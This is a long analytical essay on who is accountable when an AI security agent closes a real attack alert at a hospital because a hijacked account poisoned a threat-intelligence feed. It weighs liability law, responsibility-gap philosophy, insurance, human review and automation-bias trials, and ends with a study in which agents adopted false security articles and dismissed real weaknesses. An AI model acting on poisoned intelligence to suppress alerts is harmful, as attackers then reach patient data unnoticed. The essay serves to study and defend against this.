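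Strict product liability generally applies to businesses that sell or distribute products, so a commercial feed is more exposed than a free community. As in a claim against the vendor, it usually wouldn't cover the hospital group's purely financial losses. Suing over a careless misstatement would also be difficult. In *Daniel v. Dow Jones* (1987), a New York court dismissed an investor's claim over a misleading report on a computerised news service, even though he was a paying subscriber.

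European law is closer to *Winter*. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that bad health advice in a newspaper did not make the newspaper a defective product. A column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The preamble to the new Product Liability Directive likewise says that information is not a product. A supplier might still be liable for a feed that counted as a component of the vendor's agent, but the feed here probably doesn't count as one.

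### Would liability dry up the supply?

There is little evidence that the 2015 Act increased sharing or that its lapses reduced it, though both should have happened if fear of lawsuits discourages sharing.

Thirty-five business associations told Congress in a November letter that the speed of sharing "depends on the legal certainty CISA 2015 provides". MeriTalk's account of the letter includes no figures to support this, and the associations represent companies that the Act protects.

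Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share intelligence, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" without a long-term extension. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share or sharing more. His experience counts against predictions of a sudden collapse, but it's a weak test of the effect of permanent liability, because the lapses were brief and established members had reason to expect a renewal.

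The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of indicators shared through the government's own exchange fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022. The Act was in force throughout, so something else must have caused the fall. The inspector general pointed partly to a federal agency that had stopped contributing. A 2020 review found that participation had grown since the exchange began, but that the quality of the information had improved little.

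These figures don't measure how much companies would have shared without the Act, but they do show that legal protection alone can't sustain sharing. They contain no evidence that protection improves accuracy. Another lapse could provide a better test. In July, industry groups told House leaders that Gold Eagle, the Treasury's new clearinghouse for finding and fixing software weaknesses, depends on the Act's protections. If the Act expires and Gold Eagle keeps receiving information at the same rate, that claim will look doubtful.

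The risks Dunnett and colleagues describe are mostly embarrassment, lost customers and exposed secrets, along with privacy laws that differ between countries. A narrow duty on suppliers needn't make any of these worse. It could require them to secure contributors' accounts, confirm "harmless" entries before publishing them and promptly tell subscribers about errors, without making them guarantee that every entry is true. Under this duty, the hospital's community would be accountable if it had protected the hijacked account with only a password. If it had taken all these precautions and the attacker had still got through, it would owe its members a prompt warning and an explanation, but not the cost of the encrypted files.

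## The case that accountability is shared, or that no one fully has it

The hospital group, the vendor and the sharing community each controlled something that could have kept the alert open, and each has some grounds for blaming someone else. Perhaps all three are accountable and need only settle how to divide the costs. Some philosophers writing about AI in general conclude, more bleakly, that sometimes nobody is to blame for what a machine does.

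### The responsibility gap

People usually decide who is responsible for a machine by asking whether it worked as its maker said. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gives the example of someone who burns down their house while using a candle. Normally only the user is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Operating instructions give the user control by setting out what the machine will do.

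No instructions can fully describe a machine that learns as it works. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that photographs the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses those records to choose its route. The vehicle falls into a hole. The operator on Earth didn't steer it there, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle relied on experience it gathered after landing.

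Applied to the hospital, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person is to blame for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. Nobody controlled or foresaw the agent's verdict at 03:10.
3. So nobody is to blame for that verdict.

Matthias thinks society won't give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work. It must therefore find moral and legal ways to deal with harm for which nobody can justly be blamed.

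Few people would dispute the first premise. The second depends on how narrowly one describes the event. People at the vendor could have foreseen that some entry would one day be false and that the agent would treat it as true, though not that this address would appear in this feed on this night. Matthias considers statistical knowledge of this kind useless for assigning responsibility, since knowing how often lifts run well doesn't prevent the next error. But it does seem relevant to responsibility, because a landlord who never has the boiler inspected is to blame for a gas leak even though he couldn't have known which night it would happen.

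One of Matthias's examples also counts against the vendor. He describes software that looks for lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. Its designers accepted more false alarms to make it very unlikely that the software would call a sick patient healthy. Matthias argues that a programmer who does this has done the best he could, and can't justly be blamed for the remaining errors if everyone knew the software's limits. That defense doesn't apply to the hospital's vendor, which let the agent clear an alert based on one outside listing and a log search that found nothing suspicious.

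Matthias rejects having an expert check every result, because people build these machines for situations where no expert is available. But an analyst was on duty at the hospital. The group used the agent to save the analyst's time, and a board or a court can weigh that reason.

### Many hands

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described the problem of "many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it becomes hard to say who is responsible, and each can point to another. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), who include Nissenbaum, list it alongside three other barriers to accountability that she identified: treating software errors as unavoidable, blaming the computer, and owning software without accepting liability for it.

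All four could turn up in the hospital's inquiry, in statements that are all true. The security chief says the vendor defined high confidence. The vendor says the hospital connected the feed and switched on automatic closing, and that no agent is perfect. The community says it never promised accuracy, and the contributor says a criminal was using the account.

One way to tell a problem of many hands from a responsibility gap is to imagine that a single person built the agent, ran the feed and headed the SOC, so nobody else could be blamed. If that person still seems blameless, there is a responsibility gap. In the hospital case they would look careless, since they would have known that a password thief could post to the feed, that one entry was enough to clear an alert, and that nobody would look at the alert afterwards. So the hospital's problem is mostly one of many hands.

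The real participants can reply that none of them knew all three facts. The chief may not have known how little evidence the agent needed, and the community didn't know which members let software act on its entries unchecked. But each of them could have asked with very little effort.

### What can go missing

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that Matthias discussed only one kind of responsibility, and that gaps can also arise with systems that don't learn. It distinguishes four kinds of responsibility, each of which can fail separately.

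**Culpability**, Matthias's subject, is blame for wrongdoing based on what someone intended, knew or controlled. In the hospital case, the attacker is plainly culpable, and the debate is about whether anyone else is.

**Moral accountability** is the duty to explain one's reasons to other people. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who can't tell a patient why the diagnostic software reached its conclusion. Similarly, the security chief can explain why the agent was allowed to suppress alerts, but not why it suppressed this one.

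**Public accountability** is the duty of public bodies to explain themselves to a public forum. Organisations now pass data along chains, each adding something, so a citizen harmed by corrupted data may not know whom to approach. If the hospital is public, its patients face this difficulty, because the false entry passed from a contributor's account to the community and then to the agent.

**Active responsibility** is the forward-looking duty to notice what could go wrong with a system and prevent it. People may not realise they have this duty, or may lack the skill or motivation to carry it out. An engineer at the vendor may think of the agent only as a way to save analysts' time, while the chief may regard the feed's quality as the community's responsibility.

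The last of these was probably the largest gap at the hospital, and it existed before the attacker did anything. A perfect explanation of the verdict wouldn't have closed it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci make a similar point about technical transparency in general, arguing that an explanation may come only after the harm and that people can be culpable without one. For example, a commander can be culpable for knowingly sending an unpredictable weapon on a mission in which it kills civilians.

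### The case against a gap

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Tigard argues that technology creates no responsibility gap because moral responsibility is a flexible practice that can accommodate new technologies. In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), Königs accepts that such gaps might exist but thinks those who worry about them haven't said when they occur.

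Königs imagines an engineer who builds a self-driving vehicle, makes no effort to anticipate its risks, and sends it out. She can't predict or control what it does next, and it injures bystanders. She is still to blame, because she should have tried to limit the danger first. Königs concludes that a responsibility gap can arise only when nobody has been careless or malicious. His opponents must either claim that a machine's autonomy excuses even carelessness, which is hard to believe, or identify careful conduct that would be blameworthy with an ordinary machine but blameless with an autonomous one.

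The same reasoning counters the worry that responsibility gaps will encourage recklessness. These gaps don't cover people who act recklessly, so others can still blame them, punish them or make them pay. Königs adds that people may have a duty to pay for damage even when they are not to blame.

On this view, the hospital case leaves no gap in accountability. The security chief knew that the agent would sometimes be wrong and had not tested how it handled a false entry, but still let it close alerts on every machine. That choice can be judged even if no one could have predicted the agent's verdict.

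In 2016 the philosophers Simpson and Müller argued that society can accept some AI accidents for which nobody is to blame, as it accepts the occasional collapse of a bridge, provided that everyone took reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci replied that this assumes a standard of care that may not exist yet for AI. Königs faces the same difficulty, because his argument depends on telling careful conduct from careless. Engineers have long agreed on what careful bridge-building involves, but there is no comparable agreement about how many sources an agent should consult before it closes an alert. If the vendors set the standard, they may sincerely conclude that whatever they already do is reasonable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that courts hearing medical negligence cases have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions of good practice. A court could likewise find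 the blanket permission careless even if most SOCs grant one.

In *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, Champagne argues against Königs that a responsibility gap is a problem by definition, so nobody can accept that gaps exist and be unconcerned by them. The dispute is largely about words, because Königs had already said that if gaps are problems by definition, his claim is simply that there are no gaps.

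### Whether poisoning widens the gap

Poisoning may support Matthias's argument less than it first seems to, because a criminal intended the harm, whereas no one intends for a Mars vehicle to fall into a hole. Still, the agent drew a reasonable conclusion from false evidence, so there may be no defect to trace back to a programmer.

Suppose the hospital had been careful. Its agent needs two independent sources to close an alert and may not close alerts on critical servers, and the hospital has tested it with false entries. The community that shares the threat intelligence uses strong sign-in and has a second member confirm each "harmless" entry. The attacker spends months hijacking two accounts and poisoning a separate source. He then gets an alert on a minor machine closed and works his way from there to the patient records.

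If the threat intelligence was poisoned, there may be no careless defender to blame. But in Königs's view, a responsibility gap exists only if the machine's autonomy is the reason no one can be blamed. An analyst who checked the same sources could also have been fooled, and would have had the same excuse of being deceived despite taking care. People have long accepted that excuse. Poisoning therefore gives the defenders a better excuse without creating a new kind of gap, unless the agent fell for something an analyst would have caught.

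The attacker's guilt doesn't reduce anyone else's responsibility either. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, borrows the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's point that responsibility isn't a pie whose slices shrink as more people share it. If the hospital was careless, it was still careless even though a criminal took advantage. In practice, the attacker is usually out of reach. Police may never identify him, or may find him in a country that won't extradite him, so his victims can't question him or recover money from him. They may then direct their anger at whoever is closest, such as the night analyst.

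### Too many people to ask

Kiener thinks AI produces too much responsibility. He uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous for the driver to dismiss the death as bad luck. He owes the parents an account of what happened and of the care he took. Kiener calls this "strict moral answerability", and it applies to anyone who caused or contributed to a harm and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm.

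Many people, including engineers, testers, managers and users, meet both conditions when an AI system causes an accident. Kiener argues that society can't question all of them and that picking out a few would be arbitrary.

The first half of that dilemma is less serious at the hospital, because an inquiry could question all four parties (the hospital group, the vendor, the community and the one contributor) in a week. The night analyst had a duty to guard against attacks but contributed nothing to the closure. It is harder to say whether the others caused the harm at all, since they mostly failed to stop someone else's crime, and Kiener sets aside failures to act. The vendor and the hospital played a more active part, because together they set up the agent that took the alert out of the queue.

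Kiener's view is more helpful for deciding who owes an explanation than for deciding who owes compensation. All four parties can each owe a patient a full explanation, and one party's account doesn't make the others unnecessary. But if the patient loses $1 million, the four together owe at most $1 million, and someone has to divide that amount among them.

### Dividing duties by contract

Kiener also suggests that a party can make it fair for others to hold it to account by volunteering. A contract does something similar in advance. The vendor, the hospital and the community could agree on who does what, much as Singapore's framework for agentic AI recommends:

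| Party | Before an attack | When someone finds a false entry |
|---|---|---|
| Community | Secures accounts and confirms "harmless" entries | Notifies members and the vendor within 24 hours |
| Vendor | Prevents one outside source from closing an alert; records which entries each verdict relied on | Lists every closed alert that relied on the entry within another 24 hours |
| Hospital group | Names its critical servers and limits the agent's permission on them | Reopens the listed alerts and investigates them |

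The advantage of this arrangement is that each party is liable only for what it controls, so the community isn't liable for damage to the hospital's servers, and the hospital isn't liable for a design it can't see. Investigators also know where to look.

The deadlines matter as much as the duties. Without them, the community may delete the entry and assume the vendor will trace its effects, the vendor may assume customers will recheck their own alerts, and the hospital may assume someone would have told it about a problem.

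A similar problem arises if the parties agree only to split losses. Suppose checking new "harmless" entries against a second source would cost $60,000 a year and prevent $100,000 a year in expected losses, and any of the three could do it. If they share losses equally, the check would save each party only about $33,000, so none will pay for it alone. A contract that assigns the check to the vendor, and makes the vendor bear the whole loss if it skips the check, gives the vendor a reason to spend the $60,000. The vendor would then raise its price to cover the cost.

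A community that shares threat intelligence for free may refuse to sign such a contract, and a liability cap can make it cheap for a vendor to break one.

### Joint liability and the missing attacker

Joint liability can spare victims from having to work out each party's share. A victim can collect the full amount from any one of the liable parties, which can then seek contributions from the others. The GDPR applies this rule when several controllers or processors are responsible for the same damage, and the EU's new Product Liability Directive applies it when several companies are liable for the same damage. The other defendants, rather than the victim, then bear the risk that one of them can't pay.

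Many American states have restricted joint liability, so that some defendants pay only their own share. That raises the question of what happens to the attacker's share. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Apportionment of Liability* (2000) proposes that anyone who is liable for failing to protect a victim from a particular deliberate wrong should also be liable for the wrongdoer's share. The deliberate wrongdoer is liable for the whole loss. Suppose a patient suffers a $1 million loss and a court finds all three organisations liable, with these invented shares:

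| | Share of responsibility | Owes if liable only for its own share | Most it can owe under the *Restatement* rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 40% | $400,000, which nobody can collect | $1,000,000, which nobody can collect |
| Hospital group | 30% | $300,000 | $700,000 |
| Vendor | 20% | $200,000 | $600,000 |
| Community | 10% | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| Most the patient can recover | | $600,000 | $1,000,000 |

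The *Restatement* rule makes sense here because, if the attacker's guilt reduced what the defenders owed, the defenders would owe least for the attacks they were supposed to prevent.

If the hospital group relies on a contribution claim, it may pay first and then spend years suing the vendor, whose contract may cap that claim as well. A party that expects such a lawsuit also has a reason to keep quiet about its mistakes, which delays the explanation patients need. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also warn against relying on liability law alone, because it rarely covers risky conduct that hasn't yet caused provable harm, and because a rich company may simply pay.

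### Insurance

Insurance can pay for a loss before anyone settles who was at fault. Matthias mentions it, along with taxation, as a way for society to spread the cost of accidents for which nobody is responsible. The hospital group's cyber insurance would typically cover much of the cost of a ransomware attack, up to the policy's limit, whether an analyst or an agent missed the alert.

The insurer could refuse to pay if the hospital had misdescribed its defences. In 2022, Travelers sued to cancel a policy held by the electronics manufacturer International Control Services, saying the company had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication, a second sign-in step. The company agreed to the cancellation within weeks. A hospital that told its insurer that analysts review every alert, and later let an agent close some of them, could face the same argument.

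After paying for a loss, an insurer can usually take over the customer's claims against others. Lexington and Beazley did this in 2018, when they sued the security firm Trustwave to recover $30 million they had paid over a breach at the payment processor Heartland. But an insurer gets no better rights than its customer had, so the vendor's liability cap would still apply.

Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from other kinds of cover. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared optional generative AI exclusions that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for claims arising from almost any use of AI, intended for policies such as those that protect company directors. If the hospital group had such an exclusion and an injured patient sued, the insurer would argue that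 the claim arose from the agent's verdict, and the hospital group would argue that it arose from a crime.

Other companies sell insurance specifically for AI. In 2025, Armilla and underwriters at Lloyd's of London launched a policy for businesses sued because an AI tool performed worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup launched the same year, audits agents against its own safety standard and offers insurance based on those audits. This could reward vendors for being careful, which sales demonstrations don't do.

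Insurance that depends on an agent's measured performance is poorly suited to poisoning. As the earlier calculation showed, a poisoned feed can make closing alerts do more harm than good on average while barely changing overall accuracy. An insurer that looked for a large drop in accuracy might decide that the agent had performed as promised. A hospital buying such a policy should ask whether it covers losses that occur when the agent reasons correctly from false intelligence.

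Insurers also have to worry about many customers losing money at once, since one false entry in a feed reaches every subscriber. Parametrix, which insures against computer outages, estimated that the CrowdStrike failure of 2024 cost Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft $5.4 billion, of which insurance would cover only 10% to 20%. A poisoned feed would probably do less damage, because an attacker still has to break into each victim separately. But an insurer can't easily tell how many of its customers rely on the same feed unless it asks them.

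## Can a human supervisor catch a wrongly suppressed alert?

Insurance might pay for the hospital's encrypted files, but the board would still need to know why nobody looked at the alert. One option is to make a named supervisor the decision owner for the alerts the agent closes, so that the board always has somebody to ask.

### The case for naming one person

Unlike the agent, a person can face consequences for a decision. Naming a supervisor also eases the problem of many hands, because investigators know where to start if one person approved closing the alert.

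Expecting to be questioned should also make the supervisor more careful. *When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026) draws on earlier psychological research suggesting that people who expect to justify a decision become more self-critical and work harder to find errors. A night analyst who may have to defend a closure the next morning has good reason to check the network records before approving it.

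Holding a human supervisor accountable for the alerts an agent closes improves security only if the supervisor can tell which ones it was wrong to close. Otherwise the board has someone to question, but the attacks still get through.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that a person working with an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. People hold the nearest operator responsible, even one who had little control over the system. This protects the technology's reputation and draws attention away from those who designed and managed it.

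One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so the operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but the designers had left out the display they needed, and managers had kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

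In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Vasquez had been looking at a phone, so there was some basis for blaming her. But Uber had also cut its test crews from two people to one, so she was alone in watching a car that rarely needed help.

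The night analyst could end up in a similar position if the hospital required approval for every closure. Suppose the agent proposes 2,000 closures a day, a third of them at night. An analyst who did nothing else for eight hours would have about 43 seconds for each. That is too short to search the network records. The analyst's approval would still appear in the log next to the 03:10 closure, even though the analyst had no say in which feeds the agent trusted.

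Managers might not make allowances for this. *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interaction* (2022) concludes that outside observers may overestimate how much a user contributed to an outcome, and so blame someone who was right to trust the system. However, Elish's argument doesn't apply to every supervisor. The security chief chose the agent's permissions and could have changed them, so holding the chief accountable isn't scapegoating. Whether holding an analyst accountable is scapegoating depends on how many of the agent's mistakes a competent person in that position would catch.

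### Microsoft's trial

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) directly measured whether a human supervisor can catch a wrongly suppressed alert. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent he tested. The agent sorts emails that employees have reported as possible phishing and closes those it judges harmless.

He recruited 167 professional security analysts from outside the company and randomly assigned them to three groups. Each analyst classified 25 real emails as malicious or not, using screenshots, attachments and other evidence.

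- **Control group (52 analysts):** saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- **Aware group (56):** saw the agent's verdict on each email and could read its explanation. The emails it called malicious came first.
- **Blind group (59):** saw the emails in the same order as the aware group, but without verdicts and without knowing that an agent had sorted them.

Pay depended on speed and accuracy. Spotting a malicious email earned four points and clearing a harmless one earned one, because a missed attack does more harm than a false alarm.

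The agent had judged all 93 emails in the collection correctly, so Bono planted two false verdicts in each queue and attributed them to the agent. One called a malicious email harmless, and the other called a harmless email malicious. He gave each false verdict a plausible explanation that didn't obviously conflict with the email. He also told the aware group that the agent was right about 80% of the time when it called an email malicious and 95% of the time when it called one harmless.

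| Email | Agent's verdict | Aware group wrong | Control group wrong | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 12% | 18% | 0.367 |
| Harmless | Not malicious | 14% | 35% | 0.009 |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted error) | 54% | 48% | 0.568 |
| Malicious | Not malicious (planted error) | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the agent had no effect. A false "malicious" verdict had no significant effect, but a false "not malicious" verdict made analysts far more likely to miss an attack. Each analyst saw one such email, so the percentages represent roughly 26 of 56 analysts in the aware group and 9 of 52 in the control group.

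The agent was still useful overall. Analysts who reviewed only the emails it called malicious would have found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, mainly because they would have had far fewer to read. That estimate assumes the agent was as accurate as it was on the original 93 emails. If it were only as accurate as the planted errors made it seem, analysts would have found 5.0 times as many per minute, and the share of malicious emails they found would not have differed significantly from the control group's. If malicious emails also made up 20% of all emails instead of about 12%, the figure would have fallen to 3.1 times.

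Bono reports that analysts didn't automatically accept the agent's verdicts of "malicious". The table supports this, but the verdict that mattered in the hospital case was "benign".

The results may not carry over to other alerts, because judging phishing emails is a narrow task and an analyst can often see what is wrong with an email by reading it. The agent's real errors may also be harder or easier to spot than the planted ones. The order of the emails may account for part of the gap, because the aware group always saw the wrongly cleared email after those the agent had called malicious, while the control group could see it at any point. The blind group could help separate the effect of the order from the effect of the verdict, but the paper's results on planted errors don't include that group.

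The trial is also relevant to a question the negligence claim left open, whether requiring an analyst's approval would probably have saved the hospital's files. Analysts who saw the false verdict caught 54% of the attacks, just above the 50% threshold that civil courts usually apply. With only 56 analysts, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, so the true rate could be below 50%, and lawyers for either side could use the figure.

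### Two readings of the result

Bono concludes that there is "little benefit" in showing analysts the emails the agent considers harmless, because the analysts mostly agree with it and the review takes time. He recommends letting the product keep closing those emails.

But his figures also show that the analysts caught 54% of the wrongly cleared attacks, while automatic closing would catch none. Whether the review is worth the time depends on how often the agent is wrong. Analysts in the aware group spent about 1.8 minutes on each harmless email. (The paper gives the times in seconds, but they are presumably minutes, since nobody could examine an email and its attachments in two seconds.) If one "not malicious" verdict in 20 is wrong, as Bono told the analysts, reviewing those emails catches an attack for every 67 minutes of work, which seems well worth it. If only one in 1,000 is wrong,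 each catch takes about 56 hours, and Bono's conclusion looks much more reasonable.

The opposite view is that people should review these closures without seeing the agent's verdict. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research in which people relied less on an AI when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation, which reduced over-reliance. It also notes that explanations can increase over-reliance, but that they help when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the whole task alone. The agent's explanation at the hospital, that a trusted feed listed the address as harmless, would be hard to check.

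Hiding the verdict also led analysts to wrongly flag more harmless emails, 35% in the control group compared with 14% in the aware group. Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell two things apart from how much evidence they want before choosing one. Its standard measure of telling things apart, d′, is about 1.3 for the control group and about 1.2 for the aware group on emails that the agent had called harmless. The verdict therefore seems to have made analysts much less suspicious, but only slightly worse at telling malicious emails from harmless ones.

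Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used the same theory in an online experiment with 290 people and found that showing people a recommendation lowered the amount of evidence they required. For a wrongly suppressed alert, that would mean the supervisor accepts the agent's "harmless" judgment too easily.

Another option is to show reviewers evidence without a verdict. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that suggests which information to look at and presents evidence for and against each type of attack. In a test with 13 people who weren't security analysts, accuracy rose by 21.1% and the time per alert fell by 24%. The test compared using the assistant with having none, so it doesn't show that evidence alone works better than a verdict. The researchers had also removed network addresses from the data, so participants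 couldn't check them against any threat intelligence feed, poisoned or not.

### Does accountability make people check?

Automation bias is accepting a machine's verdict without enough checking. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. The case for a named supervisor would be much stronger if accountability reliably reduced this bias.

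Psychologists distinguish omission errors, in which a person overlooks a problem that the machine didn't flag, from commission errors, in which a person follows the machine's wrong advice. An analyst watching the agent's stream of closures risks an omission error, and an analyst who approves a wrong closure makes a commission error.

Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment that measured both. Eighty students performed tasks modelled on flying an aircraft, and half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid gave no warning of six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid gave wrong advice on six other occasions, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times, even though they knew that the aid could be wrong and that their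 gauges were always right. As in Microsoft's trial, people with the aid did better overall but worse where it failed.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick then tested accountability on a similar task in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), the classic evidence for making a named supervisor accountable. Students who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer automation-bias errors.

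When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made professional pilots accountable in a flight simulator, the pilots' performance, unlike the students', did not change significantly. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But this doesn't show that the feeling caused the checking, since conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. Security analysts are probably more like the pilots than the students, because they already know that mistakes at work have consequences.

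Later studies are also mixed. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students had to identify targets in simulated combat. Those with a less reliable aid made more errors only if they were not held accountable.

In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), 93 people, mostly students, chose job applicants using an AI's ratings, some of which were wrong. Telling people that they were responsible and would have to explain their choices didn't make them check more. Warning them that the system made errors increased checking on some measures. In the first of two tasks, people who were warned opened an average of about 15 pages of detailed information, compared with about 8 in the group given only basic instructions. Neither message led people to choose better applicants.

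Le and Kunz ran six experiments with 1,370 participants, who checked AI-written material such as advertisements and customer reports. In the first, they told some participants to verify everything thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager, and told others to do only basic checks. Those who felt less accountable reported more complacency, and more complacent people accepted more false statements. But accountability had no significant direct effect on whether people accepted the false statements, so the evidence depends on participants' reports of their own attitudes. In another experiment, low accountability led to the most complacency when the task was complex and the workload heavy, as they often are in a security operations center.

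These studies give some support for holding supervisors accountable, particularly for the accuracy of their decisions, but they don't suggest that accountability alone would be enough. Kupfer and colleagues' results support telling reviewers how the agent can go wrong, for example that a single false feed entry can make an attacker's server look safe. *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (2026), an experiment on accountability for AI errors, is due to finish in December 2027.

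### Which closures to review

A careful supervisor can catch only the closures that reach them. Suppose the agent suppresses 2,000 alerts a day, two of them wrongly, and the hospital has a supervisor review a random 2%, or 40 alerts. If the supervisor sees the agent's verdict and misses 46% of attacks, as in Microsoft's trial, each wrongly suppressed alert has a 2% chance of selection and then a 54% chance of being caught. The chance of catching at least one on a given day is:

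1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.54)² ≈ 0.021

With a daily chance of about 2%, the supervisor would take nearly seven weeks on average to catch a first wrong closure, while the hospital's attacker needed nine days. Hiding the verdict from the supervisor would raise the daily chance only to 3.3%, because the supervisor would still never see most of the wrong closures.

The hospital could instead choose which closures to review by how the agent reached them. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 closures rested on a single outside source, including both wrong ones. A supervisor who reviews all 100 would catch at least one wrong closure about 79% of the time if the verdict is visible (1 − 0.46²) and about 97% of the time if it is hidden (1 − 0.17²).

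The table also uses the trial's times and false-alarm rates. In the last three columns, the first figure is for reviewers who see the verdict and the second for reviewers who don't.

| Closures reviewed each day | Chance of catching at least one attack | Hours of review | Harmless alerts reopened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 2% (40) | 2.1% / 3.3% | 1.2 / 1.6 | 6 / 14 |
| All that rest on one outside source (100) | 79% / 97% | 3 / 4 | 14 / 34 |
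| All closures (2,000) | 79% / 97% | 60 / 80 | 280 / 699 |

Choosing the right closures to review matters far more than reviewing more of them. If the supervisor can see the agent's verdict, reviewing a random 100 of the 2,000 closures would give only about a 5% chance of catching a wrongly suppressed alert. Reviewing all 2,000 does no better than reviewing the right 100 and takes 20 times as long.

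For the selected 100, hiding the verdict is probably worth the extra false alarms. It reopens about 20 more harmless alerts a day, which costs roughly $1,000 assuming $50 per investigation, as before. It also catches 0.58 more attacks a day on average. Leaving aside the extra hour of review, hiding the verdict saves money if a missed attack costs more than about $1,800.

### Where the calculation could fail

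The 79% and 97% figures hold only if both wrong closures are in the group of 100. An attacker who plants the same false information in two sources would keep the wrong closures out of that group. The hospital also can't select the group unless the agent records which evidence each verdict relied on. The hospital should give closures that followed an empty log search a similar review, because the agents in Tsegai and colleagues' tests often dismissed real attacks after finding nothing.

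The calculation also treats the two errors as independent. If one false listing caused both, a reviewer who believes it the first time will probably believe it again. In the extreme case, where the reviewer catches either both errors or neither, the chance of catching at least one falls from 79% to 54% when the verdict is shown, and from 97% to 83% when it isn't.

Both miss rates may also be too low for this work, because people tend to overlook things they rarely find. A fifth of the emails in Microsoft's trial were malicious, while only two of the 100 selected closures are real attacks. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

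Poisoning creates a further problem that the trial didn't test. The control group there had the emails themselves to examine, and nobody had tampered with them. A supervisor at the hospital who didn't know the agent's verdict might still look up the address in the same feed, see it listed as a harmless update server, and close the alert for the same reason the agent did. So even when the verdict is hidden, the supervisor also needs evidence from another source, such as the person who maintains the hospital's server and knows where it gets its updates.

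The hospital can measure how well its review works by adding staged attacks to the closed alerts that supervisors examine. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into the X-ray scans their screeners watch, which also makes threats less rare. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* calls for this kind of evidence, including tests of whether people can still detect a system's failures after using it for a long time. At least one staged attack should come with a false feed entry, since a supervisor who catches the others may still miss that one. If supervisors miss half the staged attacks despite working carefully, the security chief knows the review is inadequate and must improve it or justify the risk to the board. It would then be hard to defend blaming the supervisor on duty for the next real miss.

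## Could the poisoning have been detected, before or after the decision?

If the hospital's board asks why nobody noticed the false entry, everyone involved can answer that it had the right format, came from a respected member's account and described something ordinary. That answer excuses them all if nobody could have recognised the problem, but it is a much weaker excuse for anyone who could have caught it with little effort.

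American courts often judge carelessness by a rule from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which Judge Learned Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose the agent runs one more automated check on each of the 100 closures a day that rest on a single outside source, and each check costs 11 cents, which is what the AIDA agent built by Tsegai and colleagues cost to run on a whole alert. The bill is about $4,000 a year. With $10 million at stake, the checks pay for themselves if they lower the yearly chance of such a loss by 0.04 percentage points. Cost is therefore a poor excuse for skipping them, and a better one would be that no check could have detected the poisoning.

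### What an agent can check for itself

In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) tested when an AI agent accepts or rejects a false security article. Their agent looked for ways to exploit software weaknesses rather than triaging alerts. They tested it on 11 security competition puzzles and 11 real vulnerabilities, using models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. In some tests they gave the agent a false article directly, and in others they added it to a library of 8,651 articles and let the agent find it. They counted the article as adopted if the agent's plan depended on a claim found only in that article.

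When no accurate article competed with the false one, the models adopted the false article's claim in every reported comparison: Claude on 5 of 5 puzzles, GPT-5.3 on 9 of 9 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on 9 of 9. On four of those nine puzzles, the agent dismissed a real weakness, which is the study's closest match to suppressing a real alert.

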